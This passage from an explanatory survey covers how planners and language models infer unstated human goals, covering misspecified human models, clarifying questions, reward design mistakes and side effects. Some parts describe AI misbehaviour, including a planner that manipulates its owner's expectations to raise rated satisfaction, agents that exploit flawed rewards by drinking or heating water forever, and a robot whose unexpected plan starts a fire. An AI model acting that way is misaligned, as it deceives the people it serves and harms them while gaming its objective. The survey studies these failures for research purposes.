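Asking people what they want also depends on an assumption, since an answer is another piece of behaviour. Someone who says they want good leaves might be lying or confused. Trusting a direct answer is usually more reasonable than assuming that someone always acts in their own interest, but the errors in the museum and office study show that this trust can also be misplaced. Planners can still learn about people, but every method has to assume something about them that their behaviour can't confirm.

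### How much does a small error matter?

No model of a person will be perfect, and even a nearly correct one can give badly wrong results. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that when actions can vary continuously, as in steering, a planner's model can predict a person's behaviour almost perfectly in every state and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

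The proof uses an unnatural kind of person, whose behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions that the planner happened to observe. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. They also proved a more encouraging result for people whose behaviour depends on their values in a regular way. Roughly, if raising the value of good tea makes someone less likely to take the red tin, raising it further must not make them more likely to take it again. In that case,

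average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how badly the model predicts the person's actions, averaged over the states they visit, and *c* is larger when their behaviour depends more sharply on their values. Halving D halves the largest possible error, so better models of people should lead to better estimates of what they want.

If the only error concerns what the person believes about the effects of actions, D is at most

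2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × Δ

where Δ is the largest total difference between the two sets of probabilities for any action. With four actions, rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 800. Suppose a person thinks that an action fails 10% of the time, while the planner thinks they would put it at 11%. Then Δ is 0.02 and the bound on D is 16. For someone who always does the same thing in each state, D would reach 16 if the planner gave each of their actions a probability of about one in nine million. The bound shows that the error shrinks as the planner's model improves, but it is much too loose to certify a particular planner.

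The experiments are more reassuring than the bound. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated how often a robot would slip, cared too much about immediate rewards, or were still learning a task. In each case, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They found the same pattern with a model of human play trained on ten people's attempts at Lunar Lander. In that test, however, the planner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

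Hong and colleagues' work has two limits that matter for a planner whose model differs from the person's. They assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. They also measure errors in the inferred reward rather than in the machine's resulting behaviour. As they point out, a small reward error can cause a large difference in behaviour in some environments, so they could not put a limit on the harm without knowing where the machine would be used. A planner that infers values using the human's model but acts on them using its own faces this risk.

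Their encouraging result also doesn't hold for algorithms that sort states into lists. In the house example, a mistake about a single door moved the nursery straight from the "ask first" list to the "no need to ask" list.

### When the person changes

An accurate model of someone can also go out of date. Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's beliefs stay the same, and Shaheen and colleagues kept them stable by never showing what happened to the elf. In ordinary use, people learn from watching what a machine does. An owner who has watched the robot use the old tin three times may mean something different by "tea" than they did on the first day. The robot should interpret each request using the beliefs the owner held when they made it.

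What people want can also change. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) argues that most methods wrongly treat a person's objective as fixed and let information flow only from the person to the machine. The paper proposes a POMDP whose hidden state includes the person's trust, expectations, comfort and satisfaction. The robot estimates these from cues such as posture and facial expression, and predicts how its own actions will change them. It is rewarded for both task progress and the person's satisfaction, so it might work more slowly for a while to regain someone's trust.

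Tsoi and colleagues propose such a planner but haven't yet tested one. In a preliminary study, students followed instructions to steer a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently, and observers who didn't know the instructions rated its competence. The ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. This shows that a robot's behaviour affects what people think of it, but not that a planner can track those opinions or that people's values change in response.

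Including satisfaction in the reward can also lead the planner to manipulate people. Tsoi and colleagues note that satisfaction depends partly on what someone expected. Suppose it equals the value of the tea minus the value the owner expected. An owner who expects tea worth 4 and gets it has a satisfaction of 0. If the robot first convinces the owner that the tea will be worth only 1, then serves tea worth 2 made from the old leaves, the owner's satisfaction is 1. A planner that gave enough weight to satisfaction would mislead the owner and serve the worse tea.

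Tsoi and colleagues argue that any agent able to influence people for the better can also influence them for the worse, and that ignoring this influence doesn't remove it. Modelling it explicitly would at least let designers restrict it, for example by limiting how quickly a robot may change someone's trust. But a limit on speed wouldn't stop the tea robot from lowering its owner's expectations a little each day.

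## Can language models find the goals that users leave unstated?

The planners in earlier sections need a formal description of what a person believes, which someone has to write or a program has to learn. A language model can start from a request in ordinary words, and it was trained on enough text about tea to predict that people prefer good leaves. In November 2026, Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models could handle the goal alignment problem, in which a machine has to infer a person's goal from a plan based on false beliefs.

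### Five hundred misunderstandings

The 500 problems covered five planning domains, with 100 in each. Each problem began with two to six goals. The robot's version left out one to five of these, and the person's picture of the starting state included two to four false facts. The person was right about what every action does, but their plan worked only if the false facts were true. On average, the person had four or five goals, and the robot's version included two of them.

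A language model had to name all of the person's goals, given the plan, the actions, both versions of the starting state and the goals the robot knew. Suppose the person wants block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and block 2 in the robot's gripper, but the robot knows only the first goal. A fully correct answer lists all three goals and nothing else.

In the first experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan asked four models for the goals directly, using two wordings of the prompt. None of the models asked a question. But both prompts required a final answer, and nobody was there to reply, so this is weak evidence of what the models would do in a conversation.

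In the second experiment, the models had to write questions first. Another language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, played the person and answered them. Sikes and Sreedharan then repeated the original prompts with the answers added. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers before and after for the two models that finished most of the problems:

| Domain | Gemma-4-26B, first wording | Gemma-4-26B, second wording | Qwen3.5-27B, first wording | Qwen3.5-27B, second wording |
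|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 → 42 | 11 → 47 | 19 → 27 | 18 → 28 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 20 → 18 | 17 → 22 | 24 → 13 | 20 → 11 |
| Driverlog | 31 → 32 | 16 → 30 | 39 → 31 | 33 → 36 |
| Rovers | 22 → 21 | 13 → 25 | 52 → 37 | 43 → 32 |
| Satellite | 4 → 8 | 1 → 10 | 12 → 11 | 1 → 11 |

A third model, Mistral-Small-24B, finished most problems only in Blocksworld, where its score rose from 3% to 7% with the first wording and to 15% with the second. The fourth, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, failed to finish most of its problems and was not used in the second experiment.

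Whether questions helped depended partly on the wording. With the first wording, Gemma's average across the five domains rose from 18% to 24%, while Qwen's fell from 29% to 24%. With the second wording, Gemma's average rose from 12% to 27% and Qwen's barely changed.

### Why the answers sometimes hurt

Qwen's accuracy fell most in Rovers, from 52% before it asked questions to 37% afterwards. The share of hidden goals it found fell from 75% to 70%, while the share of its answers containing goals the person didn't have rose from 5% to 34%. A single invented goal makes an answer wrong. This drop in accuracy amounts to about ten problems, since Qwen finished only 66 of the 100 before and 65 after.

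Gemma also invented more goals after asking questions. In Rovers, this cancelled out the benefit of finding more hidden goals. In Blocksworld, the share of its answers with invented goals went from 19% to 38%, but the share of hidden goals it found went from 33% to 66%, and its score rose.

Sikes and Sreedharan suggest that the invented goals explain the disappointing results, but they don't establish why the models invented more of them. The experiment's design may have contributed. DeepSeek received the person's goals and the questions, but not the plan. More than 80% of Qwen's questions were about how the plan related to the goals, such as whether the plan's calibration for a target meant that the person wanted an image of it. DeepSeek could check whether the image was a goal, but it had to guess why the plan contained a particular step. The final prompt also gave the models DeepSeek's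 answers without repeating the questions, so they could not have interpreted a bare "yes".

DeepSeek was also an unreliable stand-in for a person in other ways. It often listed every goal, leaving the model nothing to infer. At other times it misled the model, for example by claiming that the goals in the robot's file were complete. Sikes and Sreedharan didn't count how often either happened, so the gain in Blocksworld may be partly due to the model copying the listed goals, and the losses elsewhere may be partly due to bad answers.

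### Do stronger models ask?

Sikes and Sreedharan tested publicly downloadable models with 24 to 70 billion parameters and left paid models to future work. The tested models were far from the strongest available in November 2026. The results show that extra information can worsen a model's understanding of the user, but not how often this happens with frontier models or with answers from real people.

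Older models rarely asked questions even when they could tell that a request was unclear. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time. The recognition figures overstate the models' ability to spot ambiguity, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous.

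Some current models do much better. *NFTBench* (2026) tests 15 models on tasks involving NFTs, unique digital tokens recorded on a blockchain. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash each succeeded on 194 of the 213 tasks. On the 13 tasks that required asking for clarification, Opus succeeded on 11 and DeepSeek on 6. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, but the weakness was common. Ten of the 15 models solved at most three of the ten artificial clarification tasks, although twelve solved more than 70% of the artificial tasks that they could carry out without asking. When few tasks require a question, failing them has little effect on the overall success rate.

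Coding agents have a similar problem. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that they often fail to ask necessary questions when left to decide for themselves. Another approach is to generate several programs for the same request and ask a question if they behave differently, but this leads to many unnecessary questions because a bug in one program can cause the difference. CONTRA filters out such questions and identified more of the necessary ones than the coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands.

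*SWE-Clar* (2026) tests nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 100 software projects with incomplete requirements. It scores how well they clarify the requirements and, separately, whether the finished software works. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the nine models, also plays the client and judges the results. All three of these tests start from incomplete requests rather than a user's false beliefs about the machine, so none repeats Sikes and Sreedharan's experiment with stronger models.

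### Training a model to ask

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that the usual training discourages models from asking questions. In that training, people compare possible replies to a request, and a complete answer that guesses the user's meaning can look more helpful than a question. Zhang, Knox and Choi instead judged each reply by the result it led to one turn later.

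For example, three users might ask "Who played Annie?", each with a different film in mind. A direct answer can satisfy only one. If the model asks "Which film?" and each user replies, it can satisfy all three, so the question ranks higher. If a question and a direct answer satisfy equally many users, the direct answer ranks higher, which discourages needless questions. Small models trained on these comparisons scored about five points higher on a standard accuracy measure than those trained on the usual judgements.

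M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, extended this idea to longer conversations. They define

value of a question = expected value of the best result after the answer − value of the best result now

and train a model to ask questions with a high value. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and turned the rest into a short request for an image. The assistant could question a simulated user who knew the full description. Its reward was the share of missing details that appeared in its final description. For each request, the researchers ran 32 conversations and reinforced the ones that scored above average. A detail that the assistant can guess raises the score of all 32, so the training mainly rewards questions that uncover what it couldn't have guessed.

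When the model could ask one question for each missing detail, it recovered 28% of the details before training and 78% after. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% both before and after, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than just guess better. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details on average.

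The researchers then tested the trained model with 76 people, who tried to reproduce photographs using an image generator and could stop answering questions at any time. With the trained model, the images were closer to the photographs, and people answered an average of 2.81 questions per image, compared with 4.90 with the untrained model. The trained model's questions were longer, so the conversations contained more words in total (267 against 194), but each image took less time.

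This is better evidence than a test with a simulated person, but the task was easier than most real requests because the participants had the photograph in front of them and so always knew exactly what they wanted. The training reward also doesn't penalise invented details, the error that hurt Qwen in Rovers. The test with people partly makes up for this, since an invented detail would usually make the image less like the photograph.

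### Keeping a list of possible goals

A system can also infer goals from an ordinary conversation, without choosing its questions for that purpose. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. It keeps a list of possible goals in plain English. For each goal, a language model role-plays a person who has it, and the system calculates how likely that person is to say what the user just said. The system then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each goal.

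The list also includes a person with no particular goal. If this "unspecified" person explains the user's words best, the system asks a language model to suggest new goals. In an example based on theirs, the list contains cocoa and noodles. With invented likelihoods and equal starting probabilities, two remarks would have these effects:

| Possible goal | Likelihood of "I'd like something sweet" | Probability afterwards | Likelihood of "I'd like something refreshing" | Probability afterwards |
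|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocoa | 0.020 | 80% | 0.001 | 20% |
| Noodles | 0.001 | 4% | 0.001 | 20% |
| Unspecified | 0.004 | 16% | 0.003 | 60% |

The system would get cocoa after the first remark and look for new goals, such as getting lemonade, after the second. It can detect that none of its hypotheses fits and add another. This partly solves the problem of the robot whose hypotheses didn't include the possibility that its owner might want a tin left sealed.

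The benefits for users were less clear. Ma and colleagues tested the system on grocery shopping and simulated household tasks, with a language model playing the user. In human ratings, the system had no statistically significant advantage over a version that kept no list of possible goals and used the whole conversation instead. It did beat a version that kept a list but simply asked a language model which goal was most likely.

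A later paper, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), describes a version that compares possible goals in pairs. In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, this method always picked the right answer when the candidates included it, while simpler prompts were right 56–63% of the time. When the system had to generate the candidates itself, it was right only 33% of the time, slightly less often than a model that answered the question directly. The system therefore had more trouble generating the right goal than ranking it. On the full tasks, at least one version of the system matched or beat systems without a list of candidate goals, at a somewhat higher cost.

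### Learning goals from actions

Inverse planning can infer goals from what people do, but it may be too slow for a robot that needs to help straight away. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, do most of this work during training. Their language model watches someone's actions and produces several hypotheses about the person's goals or beliefs, each with a probability. Nobody has to label what the person actually wanted, because the reward depends only on how well the hypotheses explain the actions:

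reward = Σ qᵢ · [log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ

Here mᵢ is a hypothesis and qᵢ is the probability the model gives it. A planner or another language model estimates how likely the actions are under each hypothesis. P(mᵢ) is how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. The last term rewards the model for spreading its probability over several hypotheses.

In the earlier example of the two tins, someone who wants the old leaves has an 88% chance of taking the red tin, and someone who wants the good leaves has a 27% chance. Suppose both goals were equally likely beforehand and the person takes the red tin. A model that then treats the old leaves as the certain goal gets a reward of −0.82, and one that stays at 50% gets −0.72. This reward is highest, at −0.55, for a model that gives the old leaves a probability of 77%, which is the answer from Bayes' rule.

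In simulated household tasks, a helper using a small trained model completed the work 19.1% faster than a person alone. The improvement was 2.3% with the same model before training, 9.4% with GPT-5.2 and 17.7% with Gemini 3 Flash. Without the last term in the reward, the trained model's improvement fell to 5.2%. In a simpler grid world, the trained models gave speedups of 23% and 24.5%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave none because their guesses about the goal kept changing, which made the helper keep changing direction.

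Twelve people also tried the household helper. The trained model made them 19.7% faster and Gemini 3 Flash made them 23.4% faster, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. The trained model, which is small enough to run locally, came close to a much larger one, although both larger models in these tests were well behind the best models by late 2026.

The plausibility term P(mᵢ) discourages invented goals. Without it, the model could get a high reward by including every available object in its guess, since almost anything the person did would then fit. But a language model estimates plausibility using common sense, so the system may reject a real but unusual goal.

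### Two kinds of user model

In Mechergui and Sreedharan's approach, the human's model is a separate file. Someone can find and correct the false belief in it that the robot can climb a ladder, then see how the robot's questions change. But the planner can't take milk into account unless someone has included a fluent for it.

A language model could easily suggest milk, but its picture of the user is implicit in its internal calculations. Asking the model to describe that picture is of limited help, since Su and Cardie's models could recognise an ambiguous question and still answer as if it were clear. Sikes and Sreedharan gave their models an explicit human model, but the models could still reason from it incorrectly. In Driverlog, Gemma scored 31% before any questions with one prompt wording and 16% with the other, although the files and the plan were the same.

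Systems that keep a list of goals can be only partly inspected. Anyone can read the goals in Ma and colleagues' list, but the part of their system that chooses actions also receives the conversation, so it may act on something that isn't in the list. They report much higher interpretability scores than for systems without a list, but acknowledge that they expected this because the scoring penalises systems that show no goals. In MindZero's household tests, a separate planner acts on the listed goals, which ties the help more closely to the list, but how the model arrived at those goals remains hidden in its weights. MindZero also doesn't model what people think about each other's minds, so it doesn't represent the tea drinker's beliefs about what the robot will do.

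A language model could propose goals, and a planner could then simulate the person's plan in the human's model, as Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm does, and delete any proposed goal that isn't true at the end. Sikes and Sreedharan didn't test this, but it would remove at least some of the invented goals. For the tea drinker, a language model might propose good tea, milk in the cup and a climbed ladder. The planner would delete the milk, because the owner's plan never adds any. The ladder would pass the check, so the robot would still have to ask about it.

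## How does this change the way objectives are specified?

In the standard set-up, a person's part ends once they have written the objective. If the planner treats the objective as evidence of what the person wants, writing it starts an exchange. When the owner asks for tea, the robot might ask whether the ladder matters, or mention an old tin within reach. The owner might answer, reword the request, or move the good leaves to a lower shelf. How much of this exchange people need depends on what they can specify well on their own.

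### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people an hour to train a simulated agent to keep itself fed. All the participants had training in reinforcement learning, and most were PhD students. The agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, in which it isn't hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

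Participants could have used the score as the reward, giving the agent 1 when it wasn't hungry and 0 when it was. Every available algorithm could learn from that reward. But 97% of them added rewards or penalties to guide the agent, and 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. With those functions, an agent that maximised the reward would not get the best score in at least some layouts of the grid.

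One participant gave the agent a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. In the hardest layout, where the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy for this reward function is to drink forever and never eat, even though each number looks reasonable. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 per step. If it goes to the food, it can eat for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty, which earns about 7 more than drinking would. Walking back hungry and thirsty then loses 11.7 compared with drinking.

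Most participants (83%) chose rewards by ranking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. They knew how the grid worked but misunderstood how the agent would use their rewards, so a robot that corrected only their beliefs about the grid would not have helped them. Expectation alignment allows for this kind of error because it includes a person's guess about how the planner chooses.

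Trial and error didn't reliably fix the problem. Participants tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each. Booth and colleagues found that, of the 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person abandoned a function that scored about 138,000 over all of training with one algorithm, and submitted one that scored about 1,000. In a separate experiment with 5,196 reward functions, the functions' rankings with a discount factor of 0.99 were almost uncorrelated with their rankings at 0.8 (the correlation was 0.07).

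The study used one small task, but its participants designed reward functions by trial and error, which is the usual method. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had designed their latest reward function this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same for all eight driving projects whose researchers described their process.

A machine can make the trials more informative by choosing them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that proposes test environments where the current reward function might go wrong. In one, the road had only two other cars and looked easy, but the simulated car crashed. These tests led to better reward functions than random or difficult-looking ones did, although the designers in the experiment were simulated.

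### When a means becomes an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that rewarding a useful step as well as the result can ruin the outcome, even though the extra reward points the machine in the right direction. A tea robot can illustrate the paper's three-state example. The robot waits for a delivery of rare leaves, which has a 1 in 15 chance of arriving at each time step. Once the leaves arrive, it heats the water, for a reward of −1, and then serves the tea, for a reward of 20, before waiting for the next delivery.

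One round takes 17 steps on average and is worth 19, or about 1.1 per step. Suppose the owner gives the robot a reward of 2 for heating the water, because tea needs hot water. A full round then earns 22, or about 1.3 per step, but the robot can earn 2 per step by heating the water and never brewing. It therefore heats water indefinitely, and the owner loses 1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

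Marklund and colleagues proved that in this kind of example even slightly confusing means with ends has this effect, if the end is valuable enough and rare enough. They expect the same problem in other environments where the machine can't reach the end often but can stay at the means indefinitely.

Machines can also learn the error from people's choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. A standard method for learning rewards assumes that people judge only what they are shown, but people also consider what will follow. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people compare single steps in this way, the method learns a reward function that counts everything they expect to follow from a state as part of that state's reward. With that reward function, the tea robot would again heat the water forever.

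Goals can contain the same mistake. For example, an owner might insist on the ladder only because they think it leads to the good leaves.

### Instructions for a colleague and for a machine

People may specify more of these means when they don't trust the machine to find its own. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 software engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution to describe a project that would take several months. Each participant spent 20 minutes writing for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing for an AI system, in varying order.

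The descriptions written for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175. Colleagues were told the purpose of the project, some possible directions and open questions, while the AI was given templates, lists of sources and rules about when to stop and check in. One participant worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, while a colleague would understand that the project needed something simple.

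This is direct evidence that people fit an objective to their beliefs about who will carry it out, as Mechergui and Sreedharan's account of misalignment assumes. It doesn't show whether those beliefs were right, because no AI or colleague carried out the projects. Participants were thinking of models such as GPT-5 and Claude 3.7, so some of their worries may be out of date. If so, their detailed instructions could do harm, because a capable system that follows every prescribed step will miss better routes that its user didn't know it could take.

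The participants wanted to treat an AI only partly like a colleague. They liked not having to motivate it and valued its ability to read large amounts of material. But they wanted it to question the request before starting work, which they felt current systems rarely did.

### Are goals easier to state than rewards?

Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that people find it natural to think in goals. The experiment with the hungry agent gives this some support. The researchers gave participants a correct description of the task, and about half of them translated it into rewards that described a different task. This shows that people make mistakes when they translate a goal into rewards. Because the description was supplied, it doesn't show that people can state their own goals completely, and the tea drinker is an example of someone who can't.

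Goals also leave out things that rewards can express, such as how much battery charge a better cup of tea is worth. When Petridis and colleagues let people write whatever they liked for an AI, they added a great deal to the goal. Neither study had the same people express one of their own wishes both ways. The evidence fits a modest version of the claim, that people are better at naming a result they want than at assigning a value to every state on the way to it, though they still need help with whatever they forgot to name.

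### Permission to change things

A planner can assume that people would rather it left alone everything outside the stated goal. Zhang, Durfee and Singh illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a building to turn off a switch. Every route requires it to dirty a carpet, move a box or open a door, and nobody has told it whether any of these is acceptable. The robot can go ahead if it learns that it may dirty the carpet, or that it may move a particular box and open a particular door. It therefore asks questions such as "Can I move box b1 away?"

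The robot needs only a list of the features that someone might care about. It doesn't need to know what its user believes, which is a large advantage over goal alignment. The drawback is that it may ask about changes that nobody would notice.

Klassen and colleagues judge side effects by how they affect other people and machines in the same environment. In one of their test problems, a truck leaks oil in every cell it drives through, and animals can no longer enter those cells. A planner that counts only changed facts would favour a route that pollutes few cells. But a slightly longer route may be better for the animals if the short one cuts them off from where they need to go.

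Their 2022 paper has three versions of the idea, which the technical appendix by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, calls fluent-preserving, policy-preserving and goal-preserving. Suppose the tea robot has a housemate to consider, who takes milk from the fridge every morning:

| What the robot does with the milk | Few facts changed? | Does the housemate's routine still work? | Can the housemate still have milk? |
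|---|---|---|---|
| Moves it to the counter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uses the last of it | Yes | No | No |
| Leaves it alone but rearranges the cups | No | Yes | Yes |

A planner that preserves only facts might use the last of the milk to avoid rearranging the cups. One that preserves goals would accept either of the other two options, and one that preserves routines would rearrange the cups. To find such plans, the planner adds costs for harm to others and runs an ordinary cost-minimising search, but somebody has to tell it which goals or routines the others have.

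Moving the milk also leaves the housemate with a false belief about where it is. In 2023, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith extended the research to these "epistemic" side effects, or changes to what others know or believe. They matter particularly for a planner that interprets requests using people's beliefs. If the robot swaps the contents of the two tea tins without telling anyone, it makes its owner's next request harder to interpret.

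Planners may soon have to deal with many more side effects. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, expect planners to use learned models that contain far more detail than a person would write by hand. People would then overlook more of what a plan could change. But the extra detail could also let a planner notice a side effect its user never thought of, and ask about it.

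### Changing the surroundings

A robot can't always avoid a side effect, however carefully it plans. If a rug covers the whole floor, a robot that pushes a box across the room will dirty it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, propose that the user put a protective sheet over the rug. The robot shows the user examples of what it plans to do, and the user picks the change with the highest value of

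reduction in harm − cost of the change

Suppose dirtying the rug does harm worth 10. A sheet that prevents this and costs 3 has a value of 7, while removing the rug, which also prevents it but costs 12, has a value of −2. The robot plans again after each change, and the process stops when the harm is tolerable or no change is worth making. The robot needs no concept of a dirty rug, because the user judges the harm. For that reason, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein restrict the method to side effects that are unpleasant but not dangerous.

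Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan's method finds the changes without asking the user to watch the robot. In their example, someone asks a robot to water the plants in a greenhouse and expects it to use a watering can. The robot uses a hose, which the person didn't know it could do, and the spray shatters the hot lamps and starts a fire.

Sikes and colleagues define goal state divergence as the set of facts that are true in the state the person expected or in the state the robot reaches, but not in both. Often nobody knows exactly which plan the person has in mind, so they also define two bounds:

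- the upper bound is the largest number of differences between any state the person's model allows as a result and any state the robot's model allows
- the lower bound is the smallest such number.

In the small version of the tea example, suppose that the person and the robot each consider only their shortest plans, and that the owner knows about any change to the kitchen. The two possible changes are putting the good leaves on a low shelf and throwing away the old tin.

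| Change | What the owner expects | What the robot achieves | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | tea made, good tea, ladder climbed | tea made | 2 | 2 |
| Low shelf | tea made, good tea | tea made, with or without good tea | 0 | 1 |
| No old tin | tea made, good tea, ladder climbed | tea made, good tea, arm extended | 2 | 2 |
| Both | tea made, good tea | tea made, good tea | 0 | 0 |

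Moving the leaves lets the robot do what the owner expects but doesn't guarantee it, because the old leaves are just as quick. Making both changes brings the upper bound to zero.

The main definition is stricter and counts every plan that reaches the goal, however wasteful. Under it, the bounds start at 2 and 6, and making both changes lowers them only to 0 and 4, because the robot could still extend its arm or pick up more leaves for no reason. For the same reason, moving the hose to the far end of the greenhouse doesn't lower the upper bound enough to rule out a fire, so someone would have to remove the hose. Sikes's 2025 master's thesis describes how to narrow the calculation to plans that the person and the robot are likely to consider.

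The method computes a bound by building one planning problem with two copies of every fluent. The planner finds a plan in the human's model, then one in the robot's, and compares the copies one by one. The optimal solution gives the lower bound if each disagreement carries a very large penalty, and the upper bound if each agreement does.

The search for changes starts with a budget of one. The planner looks for a change to the starting state that brings the lower bound to zero, then checks whether the upper bound is within a chosen limit. If it isn't, the planner rules out that change and tries another. When no changes are left within the budget, the planner raises it by one, so the first solution it finds is the smallest.

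Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, an earlier version of the work, tested this on 125 problems from planning competitions. These are the average times, compared with a search that tries every possible set of changes:

| Domain | Planner chooses the changes | Every set tried in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 95 seconds | 415 seconds |
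| Depot (trucks and stacked crates) | 76 seconds | 396 seconds |
| Elevator | 4 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Logistics | 32 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Zenotravel (planes and passengers) | 7 seconds | 30 seconds |

The test measured speed, not how often a change to the surroundings can solve the problem. The researchers made each human model by deleting five facts from the robot's starting state, so five changes were always enough. They also rewrote the goals so every plan ended in the same state. Sikes's thesis adds a test in which a solution wasn't guaranteed. Allowing more changes, up to five, lowered both bounds, but only one of the elevator problems reached zero.

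The measure also counts every fact equally, so a greenhouse fire could count as one difference, while an open door and a misplaced watering can would count as two. Sikes suggests finding ways to tell dangerous differences from harmless ones.

### Four ways to deal with a gap

A planner that finds a gap between what it will do and what the person expects can ask a question, explain something, have someone change the surroundings, or act cautiously.

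| Remedy | Main cost | What the planner needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | The person's time for each new doubt | A list of facts to ask about | The person gives a wrong answer |
| Explain | The person's attention, and a revised request | The human's model | The person understands the fact but not what it means for the request |
| Change the surroundings | Work or money, usually once | A list of possible changes, and the human's model or a user who can judge the harm | The change gets in someone else's way |
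| Act cautiously | A slower or worse result each time | A rule about what to treat as risky | The robot also avoids things the person would like |

None of the published experiments described above compares all four on the same problems, but the best choice probably depends on how often the gap recurs. Suppose moving the good leaves takes five minutes and answering a question takes ten seconds. With a single owner, answering is faster if the robot remembers the answer. In an office kitchen where new people keep arriving with the same mistaken idea, moving the leaves saves time once more than 30 of them have arrived.

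Caution is most useful when a mistake would be hard to reverse and nobody is available to answer. The robot in the house with the locked kitchen door could wait in the hall, which protects the baby's sleep but leaves the robot useless until someone comes home. Explanation suits people who will give the robot many different tasks, because knowing that it can't climb ladders will improve all their later requests, while answering its question about tea may help only when they ask for tea.

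The remedies can also work together. The robot could explain that it can't climb the ladder, ask whether an extended arm matters, and suggest a lower shelf if the owner asks for good tea every day.

### Can people answer questions about what they never imagined?

Asking works only if people know the answer once they hear the question. This assumption was built into the main tests of the goal and expectation algorithms, where a program supplied correct answers. Small error rates matter when a robot asks many questions. On the largest Walkway grid, Mechergui and Sreedharan's robot asked about 14 questions. If a person answers each question correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all 14 answers will be right only 49% of the time, compared with 86% for three questions.

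The human studies described earlier give mixed evidence. Many answers in the museum and office tasks were wrong, but people who could see a photograph gave useful answers. Neither study tested the case that matters most here, in which a false belief leads someone to leave something out, and they then have to judge an outcome that the belief had hidden.

The reward experiments suggest how such answers could be wrong. Most experts in the hungry-agent experiment judged each state by how good it seemed and ignored what would follow. A person who hears "Do I need to avoid this state?" might do the same, and rule out a room that is unpleasant but harmless to pass through. People can make the opposite mistake and defend a state only because of what they think it leads to, as the owner does with the ladder.

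Checking the answers against the person's stated preferences doesn't fully solve this. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) presents a metric for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between behaviours. According to the paper, the result may mislead designers if those preferences don't reflect what the person truly believes.

People may specify objectives better if they can see a result instead of having to imagine it. Petridis and colleagues propose that an AI system produce an early rough draft, do one trial run of the whole task, and check in when it meets an ambiguity. They also cite crowdsourcing research in which people who hired online workers often understood what they wanted only after seeing the first wrong attempts. A tea robot could show its owner two short simulations, one ending with each kind of leaves, and ask which they prefer. The owner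 could then judge the good tea separately from the climb up the ladder, because they would see the tea arrive without anyone climbing. Petridis and colleagues haven't yet tested their proposals, and a simulation can show only effects that the planner's model includes.

Some wrong answers also do more harm than others. If an owner wrongly tells the robot to stay out of the pantry, it wastes a few steps, but if they wrongly say it can enter the nursery, it wakes the baby. A planner could therefore ask for confirmation only before doing something hard to undo. It would need to word the second question differently, or show the outcome, because someone who still holds the same false belief is likely to repeat the wrong answer.

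## What can be verified about a planner's objective?

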